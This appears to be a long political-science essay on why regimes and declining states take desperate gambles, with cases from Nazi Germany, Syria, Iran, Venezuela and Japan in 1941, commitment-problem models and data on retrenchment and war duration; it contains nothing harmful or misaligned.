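In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, which ran the Nazi death camps, gave two secret speeches in Posen, now the Polish city of Poznań. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* describes both. On 4 October he spoke for several hours to senior SS officers and talked openly about exterminating the Jews, instead of using the usual euphemism of "evacuation". Two days later he told the Nazi party's regional leaders that he had ordered the children killed too, so that they could not grow up to take revenge.

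When Himmler spoke at Posen, Germany had already lost the battle of Stalingrad and failed in its summer offensive at Kursk. *Himmler's Posen speech*, on the historian Laurence Rees's website, argues that he was largely making sure his listeners were all implicated. People who knew about the murders would find it harder to turn against the regime later.

This explanation fits the second speech better than the first. Himmler said that most of the SS officers knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together, so he had little to reveal to them. The party leaders could have claimed ignorance more easily until 6 October. In the 1970s Speer, the former armaments minister, publicly insisted that he had left before Himmler spoke that day. But in a private letter of 1971, made public in 2007, he admitted that he had been there.

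Himmler never said he wanted to bind his listeners to the regime, and he clearly also wanted their admiration. But Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had already written in his diary on 2 March 1943 that the leadership had gone too far on the Jewish question to turn back, and that this was good because people who have burned their bridges fight harder than people who can still retreat. After one of the Posen speeches, he recorded his approval of total extermination in an entry quoted in Holocaust Controversies' *Goebbels, Total War and Extermination, December 1942 to October 1943* (2015).

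It is less clear that joint guilt kept the Nazi elite fighting. When Rees asked Ian Kershaw why they held out to the end, Kershaw mentioned their crimes last. He began with the terror, which made a revolution from below impossible, and the failure of the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, after which nobody could easily organise another. Italy's king and the Fascist Grand Council had removed Mussolini in 1943, but Germany had no body that could meet and depose Hitler. Everyone accepted that only Hitler could negotiate an end to the war, and he always refused. Kershaw added that the Nazi leaders knew what they had done in the East and saw no future for themselves after the regime. In the last phase they behaved like desperados and increased the terror, which made it even harder for others to act.

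Kershaw's book on the last months of the war distinguishes party leaders from generals. Most party leaders had invested so much in Hitler's system that they saw no alternative to going down fighting, according to *The End*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. Generals with doubts mostly kept them to themselves, and Hitler dismissed those who spoke up. Kershaw gives less weight to the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, according to HistoryNet's review. Churchill had argued that a written list of the Allies' actual terms would have looked so terrible that it would only have stiffened German resistance.

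Hitler's successors surrendered within eight days of his death, although their guilt was as great as before, though by then they had nothing left to gamble with. Joint guilt probably explains why so few of these men broke with Hitler while he lived better than it explains why Germany went on fighting. If he had accepted exile in 1944, his party leaders would still have had every reason to fear defeat, but the generals might well have made peace without their consent.

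### The Alawites after Assad

Alawites make up roughly a tenth of Syria's population and live mainly near the Mediterranean coast. Assad's father, Hafez, took power in 1970 and filled the senior ranks of the army and security services with Alawites. Other Syrians came to see the whole community as part of the regime, though many Alawites stayed poor. In 1979 Islamist gunmen killed dozens of cadets, most of them Alawite, at an artillery school in Aleppo.

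The political scientist Leon Goldsmith argued in *Cycle of Fear* (2015) that this insecurity tied the Alawites to the Assads. Theodore McLauchlin argued in 2010 that an army held together by pay and promotion may desert as soon as the regime looks weak, but that soldiers from a favoured ethnic or religious group tend to stay because they doubt that the rebels would accept them.

The Alawites had reasons besides fear to stay loyal. The army and the state offered jobs in a region that had few others, conscription left young men little choice, and the regime imprisoned Alawite dissidents too. But their loyalty was not complete. In 2016 a group of Alawite community leaders circulated a declaration that distanced their faith from the regime.

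By late 2024, whatever had kept them loyal was no longer enough. Rebels began an offensive in the north-west on 27 November and took Aleppo within days, then Hama on 5 December. Soldiers abandoned their posts in large numbers, and a 50% pay rise Assad decreed on 4 December did not stop them. Reuters reported that, the night before Damascus fell, Assad told his commanders Russian help was coming, then flew out without telling even his brother, who commanded an elite division. The rebels took over the coast almost without a fight.

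So the army had mostly stopped fighting before Assad left, and his exile can't have caused the collapse. The Alawites had better reason than almost anyone to fear defeat, yet hardly any made a last stand in December. Many soldiers were exhausted and badly paid. Russia, the regime's ally, was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. The rebels also promised conscripts an amnesty, and soon opened centres where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and receive a temporary identity card. In the terms of the example, the soldiers' losses from conceding were still high, but their chance of success had fallen close to zero, and each had an individual way out.

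Three months later their fears came true. On 6 March 2025, after the new authorities began an arrest operation, fighters loyal to the old regime captured, killed or injured hundreds of government troops. Government forces and armed civilians then attacked Alawite towns and neighbourhoods. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which interviewed more than 200 victims and witnesses, reported in August 2025 that about 1,400 people had died, most of them civilians. Gunmen asked men whether they were Alawite, separated them from the women and children, and shot them. The commission found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered the killings, and concluded that both sides had probably committed war crimes.

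The massacres show that the fear was reasonable, but not how much of the loyalty before 2024 came from it. They followed an attack by Assad's former fighters, so some of his men were still willing to fight after he was safe in Moscow, and other Alawites were killed for it. Members of minority regimes elsewhere can now cite the killings on the Syrian coast as a reason to doubt promises that they will be safe if they stop fighting.

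### Tehran and Caracas without their leaders

In 2026 outside powers removed two rulers whose regimes seemed to share a fate, and the people left in charge responded very differently.

| | Iran | Venezuela |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | An Israeli strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei on 28 February | US forces seized Nicolás Maduro on 3 January |
| The rest of the leadership | The attack also killed top commanders, and more killings followed | Most of the inner circle stayed in office |
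| Successor | His son Mojtaba, about a week later | Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez, within days |
| First response | Missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and Gulf states | Protests about sovereignty, then talks about oil |
| November 2026 | No peace deal, and new US strikes | Rodríguez still acting president, with no election in sight |

*'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the strike on Khamenei's compound used US intelligence. The strike killed Khamenei, several of his relatives, the defence minister and the head of the Revolutionary Guards (Iran's most powerful military force). Mojtaba survived with wounds, but his wife died. An interim council of three took over within hours. Two days later, Vatanka (2026) wrote in *After Khamenei* that the regime was fighting the United States and Israel while facing a possible uprising. Crowds in some cities had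 celebrated Khamenei's death. Vatanka called the regime's missile attacks a gamble born of necessity, because it risked looking paralysed if it did not visibly retaliate. He thought Iran's elites feared internal unravelling as well as foreign enemies. The Trump administration was already claiming that Tehran had asked about a ceasefire.

Several things favoured the son, Mojtaba. Phenomenal World's *War and Succession* (2026) describes his ties to the Revolutionary Guards and the huge property and business conglomerate under the leader's control, whose beneficiaries wanted continuity. His wounds gave him a claim to the tradition of martyrdom that the regime had cultivated since the war with Iraq in the 1980s. The current war also ruled out a candidate like former president Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated with the West and quarrelled with the Guards. Ali Larijani, the head of the Supreme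 National Security Council, reportedly wanted a more unifying figure than Mojtaba. Larijani was killed in another assassination on 16 March.

The Guards therefore came out of the attack stronger. *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (Vatanka, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies judged the regime would probably survive, weaker but more hardline. This resembles the worked example, in which the decision passes to people who have more to lose from conceding than the leader did. But Khamenei had no offer of exile, and he was as opposed to compromise as his successors. The attack made the leadership more hardline but did not clearly make it more willing to gamble.

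In Caracas, Trump combined a threat with an offer. He warned Rodríguez that she would fare "probably worse" than Maduro if she did not cooperate, then announced that her government would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil and that he would control the proceeds. She replied on television that no foreign agent governed Venezuela, but most of Maduro's inner circle stayed in their posts, Majumdar, Jones and colleagues (2026) reported that week in *Venezuela*. By June she was giving way to much of the US agenda but keeping her own conditions for the political transition, according to Nederr's *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones*.

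Delcy Rodríguez promised elections in a speech at the United Nations in September and advertised her good relations with Trump (Público, *Delcy Rodríguez promete ante la ONU elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). In October Washington said that no presidential election should take place until Venezuela had renewed its supreme court and electoral council, because the present system could not guarantee a fair vote (Euronews, *EE.UU. descarta que Venezuela celebre elecciones por el momento*, 2026). Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she had never wished to take part in elections, but when asked about running, she said she didn't know (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026). More than ten months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez, his former deputy, was still running the country.

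Iran bargained as well, though later and from a stronger position. Iran and the United States reached a ceasefire in April. On 17 June Trump signed an initial agreement that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and immediately allowed it to sell oil freely, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). By August the talks had stalled, and a senior Iranian official announced a "fully offensive" policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

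The United States struck Iran's Qeshm island on the night of 2 November, while mediators were trying to close the gaps between the two governments. Hafezi (2026), in *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*, quotes the speaker of Iran's parliament promising that Iran would not submit. A week later, Iran's top security official said that no negotiations were under way. Iran insisted that the United States first meet seven conditions from the June agreement, and that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil, would stay shut until it did, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's top security official says no talks underway with US* (2026).

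A simple version of the shared-fate theory predicts that both governments would fight, but only one did. Venezuela's rulers also shared guilt and privilege. A local rights group counted 863 political prisoners in January, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado called Rodríguez one of the main architects of torture and persecution. If Machado had taken power, many of the rulers could have expected prison. But Washington left them in office in return for oil and obedience, so they could concede and stay free, though they lost much of their independence.

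This suggests that whether a regime's members share a fate depends partly on what their enemies offer. Iran's commanders had just seen two foreign powers kill their superiors in an attack that many in Washington and Jerusalem hoped would bring down the regime. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (2026), an Iranian diplomat explained the fear for Mojtaba's safety by saying that the United States and Israel were "bound by no commitments". The same leaders signed when Washington offered terms in June that left the regime in place and lifted the ban on its oil.

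Other differences could explain the contrast just as well. The United States raided Venezuela once and then stopped, but Iran faced weeks of bombing. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Trump's threats had strengthened the hardliners' claim that the country was fighting for its existence. Iran could also hit back with missiles or by blocking the strait, while Venezuela had no comparable way to hurt the United States. Ideology probably mattered too, since the Islamic Republic honours martyrs and Maduro's circle had long experience making deals.

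With only two cases, we can't separate these explanations. The terms on offer and Iran's ability to fight back seem to account for most of the difference. Shared fate helps explain why neither government was willing to give up power.

Neither case tests exile directly, because neither leader left by choice. Killing a leader can turn him into a martyr and warn his colleagues that they may be next. A leader who flies abroad looks more like a deserter, as Assad did. If his hosts and enemies keep their promises to him, those who remain also learn that such promises can sometimes be trusted, and they may ask for the same.

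### When members can save themselves singly

Critics of this idea can point out that regimes whose members are supposed to stand or fall together often split. The members of Italy's Fascist Grand Council had run the dictatorship with Mussolini for two decades, but on the night of 24 July 1943, 19 of the 28 voted for a motion against him, and the king had him arrested the next day.

Even the SS had defectors. In April 1945 its leader, Himmler, used the Swedish count Folke Bernadotte as an intermediary to offer surrender to the Western Allies. Karl Wolff, the senior SS officer in Italy, negotiated secretly with American intelligence, and the German forces there stopped fighting on 2 May. Wolff escaped trial at Nuremberg, but a West German court convicted him in 1964 for his part in deporting Jews to the Treblinka death camp.

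Institutions can split in the same way. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that military governments tend to break up because most officers care more about the army's survival than about ruling. If they can return to the barracks with their careers intact, they often do. Regimes built around one man usually last longer, because his followers have no comparable position to return to.

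But leaving was dangerous in most of these cases. Hitler would have had Himmler killed if anyone could have caught him. Mussolini's supporters shot five of the Grand Council members who had voted against him, including his son-in-law. An individual deal also gives less protection to people who are hated for who they are than to people who are guilty of something. A Syrian soldier's identity card might prove that he had surrendered, but it could hardly protect him from gunmen who cared only about his religion.

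A regime can also look united until shortly before it breaks up. Suppose it has ten senior members, each of whom loses 100 if its gamble fails and nothing if it succeeds. An enemy offers each of them an amnesty that would still leave him with a loss of 65, counting the job he gives up and the risk of getting caught. While all ten stay, the gamble has a 0.4 chance of success, so each member's expected loss from staying is 60 and nobody accepts. Every departure lowers the chance by 0.04. If one member leaves after a quarrel, the expected loss for the others rises to 64, and they remain. If a second leaves, it rises to 68, and they all want the amnesty.

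An offer to individuals can therefore break up a group that really does share a fate, provided its gamble depends on the people who might leave. If the regime relies on an AI system instead, defections may hardly affect its chances, as long as enough technicians remain to keep the system running. If the chance of success stays at 0.4, members who stay still expect to lose 60, so nobody accepts an amnesty that means losing 65, however many colleagues have left.

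## Why do states gamble when they fear decline?

A government can take a desperate risk even when none of its members expects punishment for losing. The usual reason is national decline, a lasting loss of power relative to the state's rivals. A declining state may start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later.

Such wars seem puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some way of dividing what is in dispute should leave both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side will be free to break it later. A rising state can promise to be generous in ten years, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise.

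### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose two states dispute a prize that is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* this year, but only *q* from next year on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, but the damage from the war takes *c* a year from each side from then on. A gain next year is worth δ times as much as the same gain now, where the discount factor δ is below 1.

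If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p* − *c* a year. Added up over all future years, that is worth

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

The most its rival can hand over this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is *q* − *c* a year. (This assumes that *q* is larger than *c*. If it isn't, the declining state would rather accept nothing than fight.) Peace is therefore worth at most

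1 + δ(*q* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

*p* − δ*q* > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

Suppose δ is 0.9, *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.11, so it attacks, because war is worth 5 to it and peace is worth at most 2.8. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.55, the left side is 0.105, which is below 0.11, so it stays at peace.

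In the first case both states would gain from a permanent deal. The prize is worth 10 over all future years, and a war would leave the declining state with 5 and its rival with 3. A permanent 60–40 split would give them 6 and 4. But within a year the rival could do better than 40% by fighting, so it would demand new terms, and both sides know this from the start. Neither has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion.

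The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.3 took ten years, at 0.03 a year, the left side would be only 0.087 in the first year and shrink after that. The rival could keep the peace by conceding about three-quarters of the prize in the first year and gradually less in later years.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a more general condition, under which war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. This condition is harder to meet because Powell lets the rising state promise everything beyond what it could win for itself in a war. In the example, a sudden fall to 0.3 still leads to war, but only narrowly, because the best believable offer is worth 4.6 and war is worth 5. A fall to 0.4 no longer does. Fearon's own version is easier to meet because he counts the cost of war once rather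 than every year, so even the state that expects a fall to 0.55 would attack. The three versions differ on close cases, but all predict war after a large and sudden fall.

The leader's own fate is not in the inequality. Offering exile or amnesty therefore changes none of its four terms, and a different leader with the same view of the national interest would make the same choice. A state may also attack when its odds are poor. If its chance of winning is 0.25 now and 0.1 later, it will still attack, since 0.16 is more than 0.11. To an outsider, this attack looks the same as a long shot taken by a frightened ruler.

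### Japan's decision in 1941

In the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and was buying most of its oil from the United States. At the end of July, its troops entered southern Indochina, a French colony, partly to frighten the Dutch East Indies into selling Japan oil. The United States froze Japanese assets and stopped oil exports to Japan, and the British and Dutch followed. The embargo came as a complete surprise to Japan's government and high command, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of a series of studies that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army after the war.

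Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil in store. On 30 October Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Planning Board, gave military and civilian leaders a forecast of how that stock would change if war began in early December and Japan captured the oil fields to the south within four or five months. The consumption figures below are calculated from his other numbers by subtraction.

| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (million tons) | Consumption (million tons) | Left at the end of the year (million tons) |
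| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.85 | 6.7 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

The reserve at the end of the second year would have lasted about eleven days. Suzuki said that if Japan waited until March to attack, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year and the country could not go on fighting. He also assumed, wrongly, that shipyards could replace the ships Japan lost.

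The political scientist Kai Quek studied the records of Japan's four imperial conferences before the war, where leaders approved major decisions in front of the emperor, and of 37 working meetings between them. He wanted to know whether the leaders had reasoned in terms of a commitment problem or scholars had read that into the case afterwards. At the conference of 2 July, before the embargo, the leaders accepted that war with the United States was possible but discussed no specific plan to attack it. At the conference of 6 September, the first three speakers all argued that Japan was growing weaker by the day and had to set a deadline.

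Briefing papers for the September conference also argued that compromise would not help, because if Japan gave way for a temporary peace, the United States would grow stronger and demand more and more until Japan lay at its feet. According to the papers, the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942, and Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. In November General Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, said he feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it just sat tight.

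The leaders were much more confident that waiting would hurt Japan than that Japan would win. At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that he wasn't sure of any victory, let alone a great one, according to the diary of Kido Koichi, the emperor's closest adviser. On 3 September Nagano said that Japan had a chance of winning now but that the chance would disappear with time. Japan had gone to war on doubtful odds before. Fearon notes that in February 1904 the army's chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan won that war, which may have made a similar gamble look more reasonable in 1941.

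The argument at these meetings has the same form as the inequality, though nobody gave numbers for it. Japan's chances were poor and would soon be much worse, and it did not trust the United States to be generous later.

Japan could also have stopped the decline by giving the Americans what they wanted. On 12 October the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, met four of his ministers. He and his foreign minister thought a deal was still possible if Japan compromised over its troops in China. Tojo, then the army minister, refused, and the navy minister left the decision to Konoe, according to JACAR, Japan's digital archive of historical records. Konoe's cabinet resigned within the week. On 5 November Tojo's government approved two last proposals, described in JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference*. Under the first, Japan would have kept troops in parts of northern China and Mongolia and on the island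 of Hainan for about 25 years and withdrawn the rest within two. Under the second, according to ibiblio, both countries would have renounced further armed advances in South-East Asia and the South Pacific, except in Indochina, and the United States would have resumed oil sales and stopped obstructing a settlement in China.

Japan is an awkward example of the theory because its decline was partly its own doing, and it could have reversed that decline by giving up conquests. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) treats Japan as a weak but rising state, and points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state has every reason to keep the peace. Japan had been rising over the previous decades, but from August 1941 its leaders saw only decline. The commitment problem still applied to any deal, because the United States could have cut off the oil again after Japanese troops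 had left China. Japan's leaders cited that kind of danger, though the argument would also have suited an army that did not want to leave China.

### Were Japan's leaders afraid for themselves?

Japanese politicians who offended the military had good reason to fear for their lives. Naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932. In February 1936 rebel army units occupied central Tokyo and killed several leading statesmen. In August 1941 a nationalist shot and badly wounded Hiranuma Kiichiro, a former prime minister then serving in Konoe's cabinet. During the talks with Washington, Time reported that the cabinet wanted oil and recognition of Japan's conquests in China, and knew it could not settle for less "and survive". "Survive" may have meant only that the cabinet would stay in office.

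In 1946 Emperor Hirohito told his aides that if he had vetoed the attack, there would have been a coup and rebels would have killed the men he trusted. He had good reason then to show that he could not have prevented the war, but the conference records can't be used to refute him. A minister who feared that officers would murder him was unlikely to say so in front of the chiefs of the army and navy, so Quek's method would probably miss such a motive even if it was strong.

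The documentary history *Japan* puts more weight on miscalculation than on conspiracy in explaining the attack on Pearl Harbor. It finds practically no role for conspiracy in the attack, unlike in the 1931 invasion of Manchuria, which army officers engineered.

Personal motives did matter, since fear of assassination probably made it harder for moderates to speak plainly. But these men feared what their own side would do if they conceded. An offer of refuge from foreign governments would hardly have changed Japan's policy. Konoe left office safely in October, and his successor took the country to war seven weeks later. Preventing the war would have required protecting a whole government from its own army while it negotiated, or persuading the army that Japan would be secure without its conquests.

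### Bargaining against the clock

Japan's leaders complained repeatedly that their own deadline left too little time for diplomacy. No one can know whether they would have reached a deal with more time, but Quek tried to test the idea in a laboratory.

Quek paired strangers to bargain over ten units in each of two stages. Player A demanded a share, and player B could accept it or start a war. At first, a war gave each player 5 units minus a cost. After a set time, it gave A 7 and B only 3, minus costs, so B stood in for a declining state. Nothing enforced A's promises. Quek randomly gave some pairs 60 seconds before the payoffs shifted and others 30. All the participants had already played fifteen rounds of a related game and knew how the bargaining worked.

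War broke out in 56% of the pairs with 60 seconds and 88% of those with 30 seconds. In theory none of them should have fought, because A could offer B enough before the shift to make war pointless. With 35 pairs in all, a difference that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

Quek calls the result indicative rather than decisive. Players in one session played the game three times, and using their second or third round instead of the first shrank the gap to 9 or 21 percentage points, which chance could explain. Both groups also faced the same loss of power, so the comparison measures the effect of haste, not of the commitment problem. Still, more than half the players fought even with the longer deadline, though they had no office to lose and nobody was going to hurt them. Some may have misunderstood the game or resented a greedy demand. Real governments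 get angry and make mistakes too, so Fearon's inequality may understate how often a sudden decline ends in war.

### Most declining powers don't fight

The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote that when the choice seemed to be between declining and fighting, "statesmen have most generally fought". MacDonald and Parent (2011) found the opposite in *Graceful Decline*. They examined all 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by economic output and did not regain it for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of these cases, the declining state retrenched, reducing its commitments to fit its means. War broke out near the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases.

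The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the same research for policymakers, compares declining powers with other great powers.

| | Declining powers | Other great powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel over five years | Down 0.8% | Up 2.1% |
| Military spending over five years | Up 2.2% | Up 8.4% |
| New alliance agreements over five years | 3.6 (large declines) | 1.75 (average) |

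Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Six of the 15 that retrenched later recovered their old rank, but none of those that refused to retrench did.

*Twilight of the Titans*, a later book by MacDonald and Parent, explains this by arguing that preventive war usually does a state more harm than good. A shallow decline is too minor to justify a war, and a deep one tends to come from problems in a country's economy or society that winning would not fix. The rival may also run into trouble, so waiting is less hopeless than the theory assumes. In the inequality, *q* may be higher than the state fears, and *c* is often higher than it admits. Even a state that wins may not keep the prize, as when Sparta lost its supremacy within a few decades of defeating Athens.

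The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a project led by the political scientist Graham Allison, gives a much bleaker count. It lists 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. But Allison starts from dangerous rivalries, and historians are more likely to remember a rivalry if it led to a war. His count also includes wars that the declining side did not start. MacDonald and Parent's method is fairer because they choose their cases by economic data alone, regardless of what happened next.

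That method can miss states that fear decline, though. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of the book, points out that it leaves out Germany in 1914, because Germany had not lost its place in the economic ranking even though its leaders feared decline. On 7 July 1914, two days after Germany had promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg talked with an aide about how fast Russia's military power was growing. Zelikow does not think he was planning a preventive war, and Fearon judges that fear of Russia made Berlin much more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one. Japan in 1941 would be just as hard to detect this way, since only four months passed between the embargo and Pearl Harbor.

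The book's 16 cases are also less varied than they look, because Britain is the declining power in six of them (Defense One, 2018). Britain had an empire it could shrink, and it was losing ground partly to the United States, with which it had become friendly. Zelikow still accepts the main argument, and thinks a longer list of cases based on what governments believed at the time would also support it.

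MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. This seems to directly contradict the commitment model, in which rapid decline causes war. A defender of the model might reply that the two mostly concern different kinds of decline, since economic rankings change over years and give both sides time to adjust, as in the example where the chance of winning falls by 0.03 a year. In the model, war comes from a loss so sudden that the rival cannot offer enough compensation in time. Great powers rarely lose economic output that quickly, so the data contain few tests of the model's most dangerous case.

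### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war between great powers because they make the losses from fighting far greater. In the example, if the attacker's losses from war were worth more than half the prize every year, it would not attack however far it expected to fall, because a single year of holding the prize in peace would be worth more than the war. Nuclear weapons also make later weakness easier to bear, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to accept whatever terms the rival dictates.

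The record since 1945 fits this argument. Zelikow mentions that the United States considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954, when it was losing its nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, but it did not attack. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe while it still had many thousands of warheads. But during these years no great power had a good opportunity to disarm another without heavy losses. MacDonald and Parent also argue that wars between great powers were already too expensive to be worthwhile before nuclear weapons existed.

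The argument is weaker where only one side has the bomb. When a rival is about to acquire nuclear weapons, power is about to shift suddenly, as in Powell's condition, and a strike beforehand may carry little risk. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 for this reason. Deterrence also depends on a state's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack. A government that expected a rival to be able to find and destroy them all within a year or two would face a very steep decline and have no reason to feel safe in the meantime.

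### Which declines lead to gambles

Slow economic decline seldom drives a state to desperate measures. The risk is much greater when leaders expect their state to lose much of its power within months or a few years and doubt that their rival will treat them well afterwards. They must also believe that force or another bold step can remove the cause. Japan met all these conditions after the embargo of 1941, because it was running out of oil and its navy could reach foreign oil fields. A state can't use force in this way to fix an ageing population or an inefficient economy.

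This last condition answers part of an objection in *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007). The objection is that fighting may not solve a commitment problem, because a rival that survives the war can keep rising and break its promises later. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total victory for either side. In the paper's model, a large and rapid shift of power is not enough to cause war, because states can deter each other if they credibly threaten a long and costly fight. Japan hoped to seize the oil and then negotiate from a strong defensive position, which would have ended the shortage without destroying the United States. But it underestimated how long the Americans would be willing to fight.

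Relying on an untrusted AI might look like a safer gamble than war. A government that would never attack a nuclear-armed rival could still give an AI system control of weapons or research to try to stop its own decline, because nobody would retaliate immediately and the harm might come much later, if at all. The restraint that MacDonald and Parent found in declining states is therefore only partly reassuring, because those states had no such option.

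Their findings could still influence a leader deciding whether to use one. In the earlier example, the leader who fears national decline would concede if he came to believe that countries often survive decline and sometimes reverse it, and so counted his nation's loss as less than 50 instead of 75.

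## Which kind of desperation has done the most damage?

A frightened ruler and a declining state may launch the same long-shot attack, but a promise of exile could have stopped only the ruler. How much such promises might have prevented depends on which motive kept the worst wars going, and two political scientists disagree about that. Hein Goemans focuses on what defeat would do to the leader, while Alex Weisiger focuses on what leaders expect to happen to their country and whether they trust the enemy to keep a deal.

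### Leaders who expect punishment for any defeat

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that a leader's willingness to accept a moderate defeat depends on the kind of regime he runs. A democratic leader who settles for a moderate loss will probably lose office, but the law protects him from anything worse. A dictator with a strong police force can usually stay in power after one. Mixed regimes, such as Imperial Germany with its Kaiser and elected parliament, repress their opponents but have to share some power with them. Their rulers are too weak to keep office after a disappointing war and have made too many enemies to retire safely, so they can expect as harsh a punishment for a moderate loss as for a total one.

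The table shows this on the same scale as the earlier worked example, where a leader loses 100 if totally defeated and nothing if he succeeds. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Regime | Leader's likely fate after a moderate defeat | His loss | Gambles if the chance of success is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | Loses office but stays free | 40 | 0.60 |
| Dictatorship | Stays in power | 20 | 0.80 |
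| Mixed regime | Loses office, then faces exile, prison or death | 95 | 0.05 |

Goemans expected most leaders to lower their demands when a war goes badly. But he expected the rulers of mixed regimes to keep theirs or even raise them, because only large gains would satisfy the people who might otherwise overthrow them.

Germany's decision for unrestricted submarine warfare is his best-known case. In a memorandum of 22 December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, estimated that Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping, including 3 million tons of neutral ships. He forecast that submarines attacking without warning could sink 3 million tons in five months, at 600,000 tons a month, and would scare away two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would then have lost 39% of its shipping and would have to make peace before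 the harvest, too soon for American troops to matter. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had resisted the plan for months, but he gave way on 9 January 1917, calling it Germany's last card.

From February to June 1917 the submarines sank about 650,000 tons of shipping a month, enough to meet what Holtzendorff had promised. But Britain began to sail its merchant ships in convoys, neutral ships kept coming, and the United States declared war in April.

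This fits Goemans's theory only in part. Some of the men who approved the submarine campaign may simply have miscalculated, since the forecast of victory in five months made it look like a sound plan. Those who feared revolution feared it for the whole ruling class, and exile for the Kaiser would not have removed that danger. They were also punished less severely than they had reason to expect. The Kaiser lived out his life in the Netherlands. General Ludendorff, who had pushed hard for the submarines, fled to Sweden and was back in Germany within months. His superior, Hindenburg, became president in 1925.

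### The few wars that do most of the killing

Most wars between states are short, and half of those fought since 1815 ended within about four months. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) sorted these wars by length and by intensity, the rate at which soldiers died. Wars that lasted more than a year counted as long.

| Kind of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
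| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Russia–Finland, Persian Gulf |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, France–Turkey |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | The world wars, Iran–Iraq |

His explanation for the long, intense wars begins with fear of decline. A small victory will not stop a state's decline, so a state that fights out of this fear has to win decisively, and the commitment problem gives it a reason to keep fighting through heavy losses.

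The state under attack may then make the war even harder to end. If it never planned to do what the attacker fears, the attacker's claim of self-defence sounds like an obvious lie. The victim concludes that its enemy simply wants conquest and would break any agreement, so it refuses to negotiate and fights until the other side surrenders unconditionally. Weisiger explains Allied policy towards Nazi Germany in this way. Hitler believed that Germany would decline permanently unless it seized land in Eastern Europe. The Allies weren't planning to bring about that decline, so they saw his attacks as a drive for unlimited expansion.

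Nobody can measure what governments feared in all 103 wars in Weisiger's main data set, so he measured how far the balance of power between the two sides had shifted in the ten years before each war, using an index of army size, military spending, population, industry and energy use. Leaders who have just seen a large shift may expect it to continue. If the shift came from a rival's temporary troubles, as when revolution weakened Iran in 1979, they may instead expect their advantage to disappear. His statistical models compare wars that followed small shifts with wars that followed large ones, holding constant factors such as terrain and the number of countries involved.

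| Predicted outcome | Small shift (10th percentile) | Large shift (90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| War lasts more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| More than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| At least one side uses a manoeuvre strategy | About 5% | About 35% |
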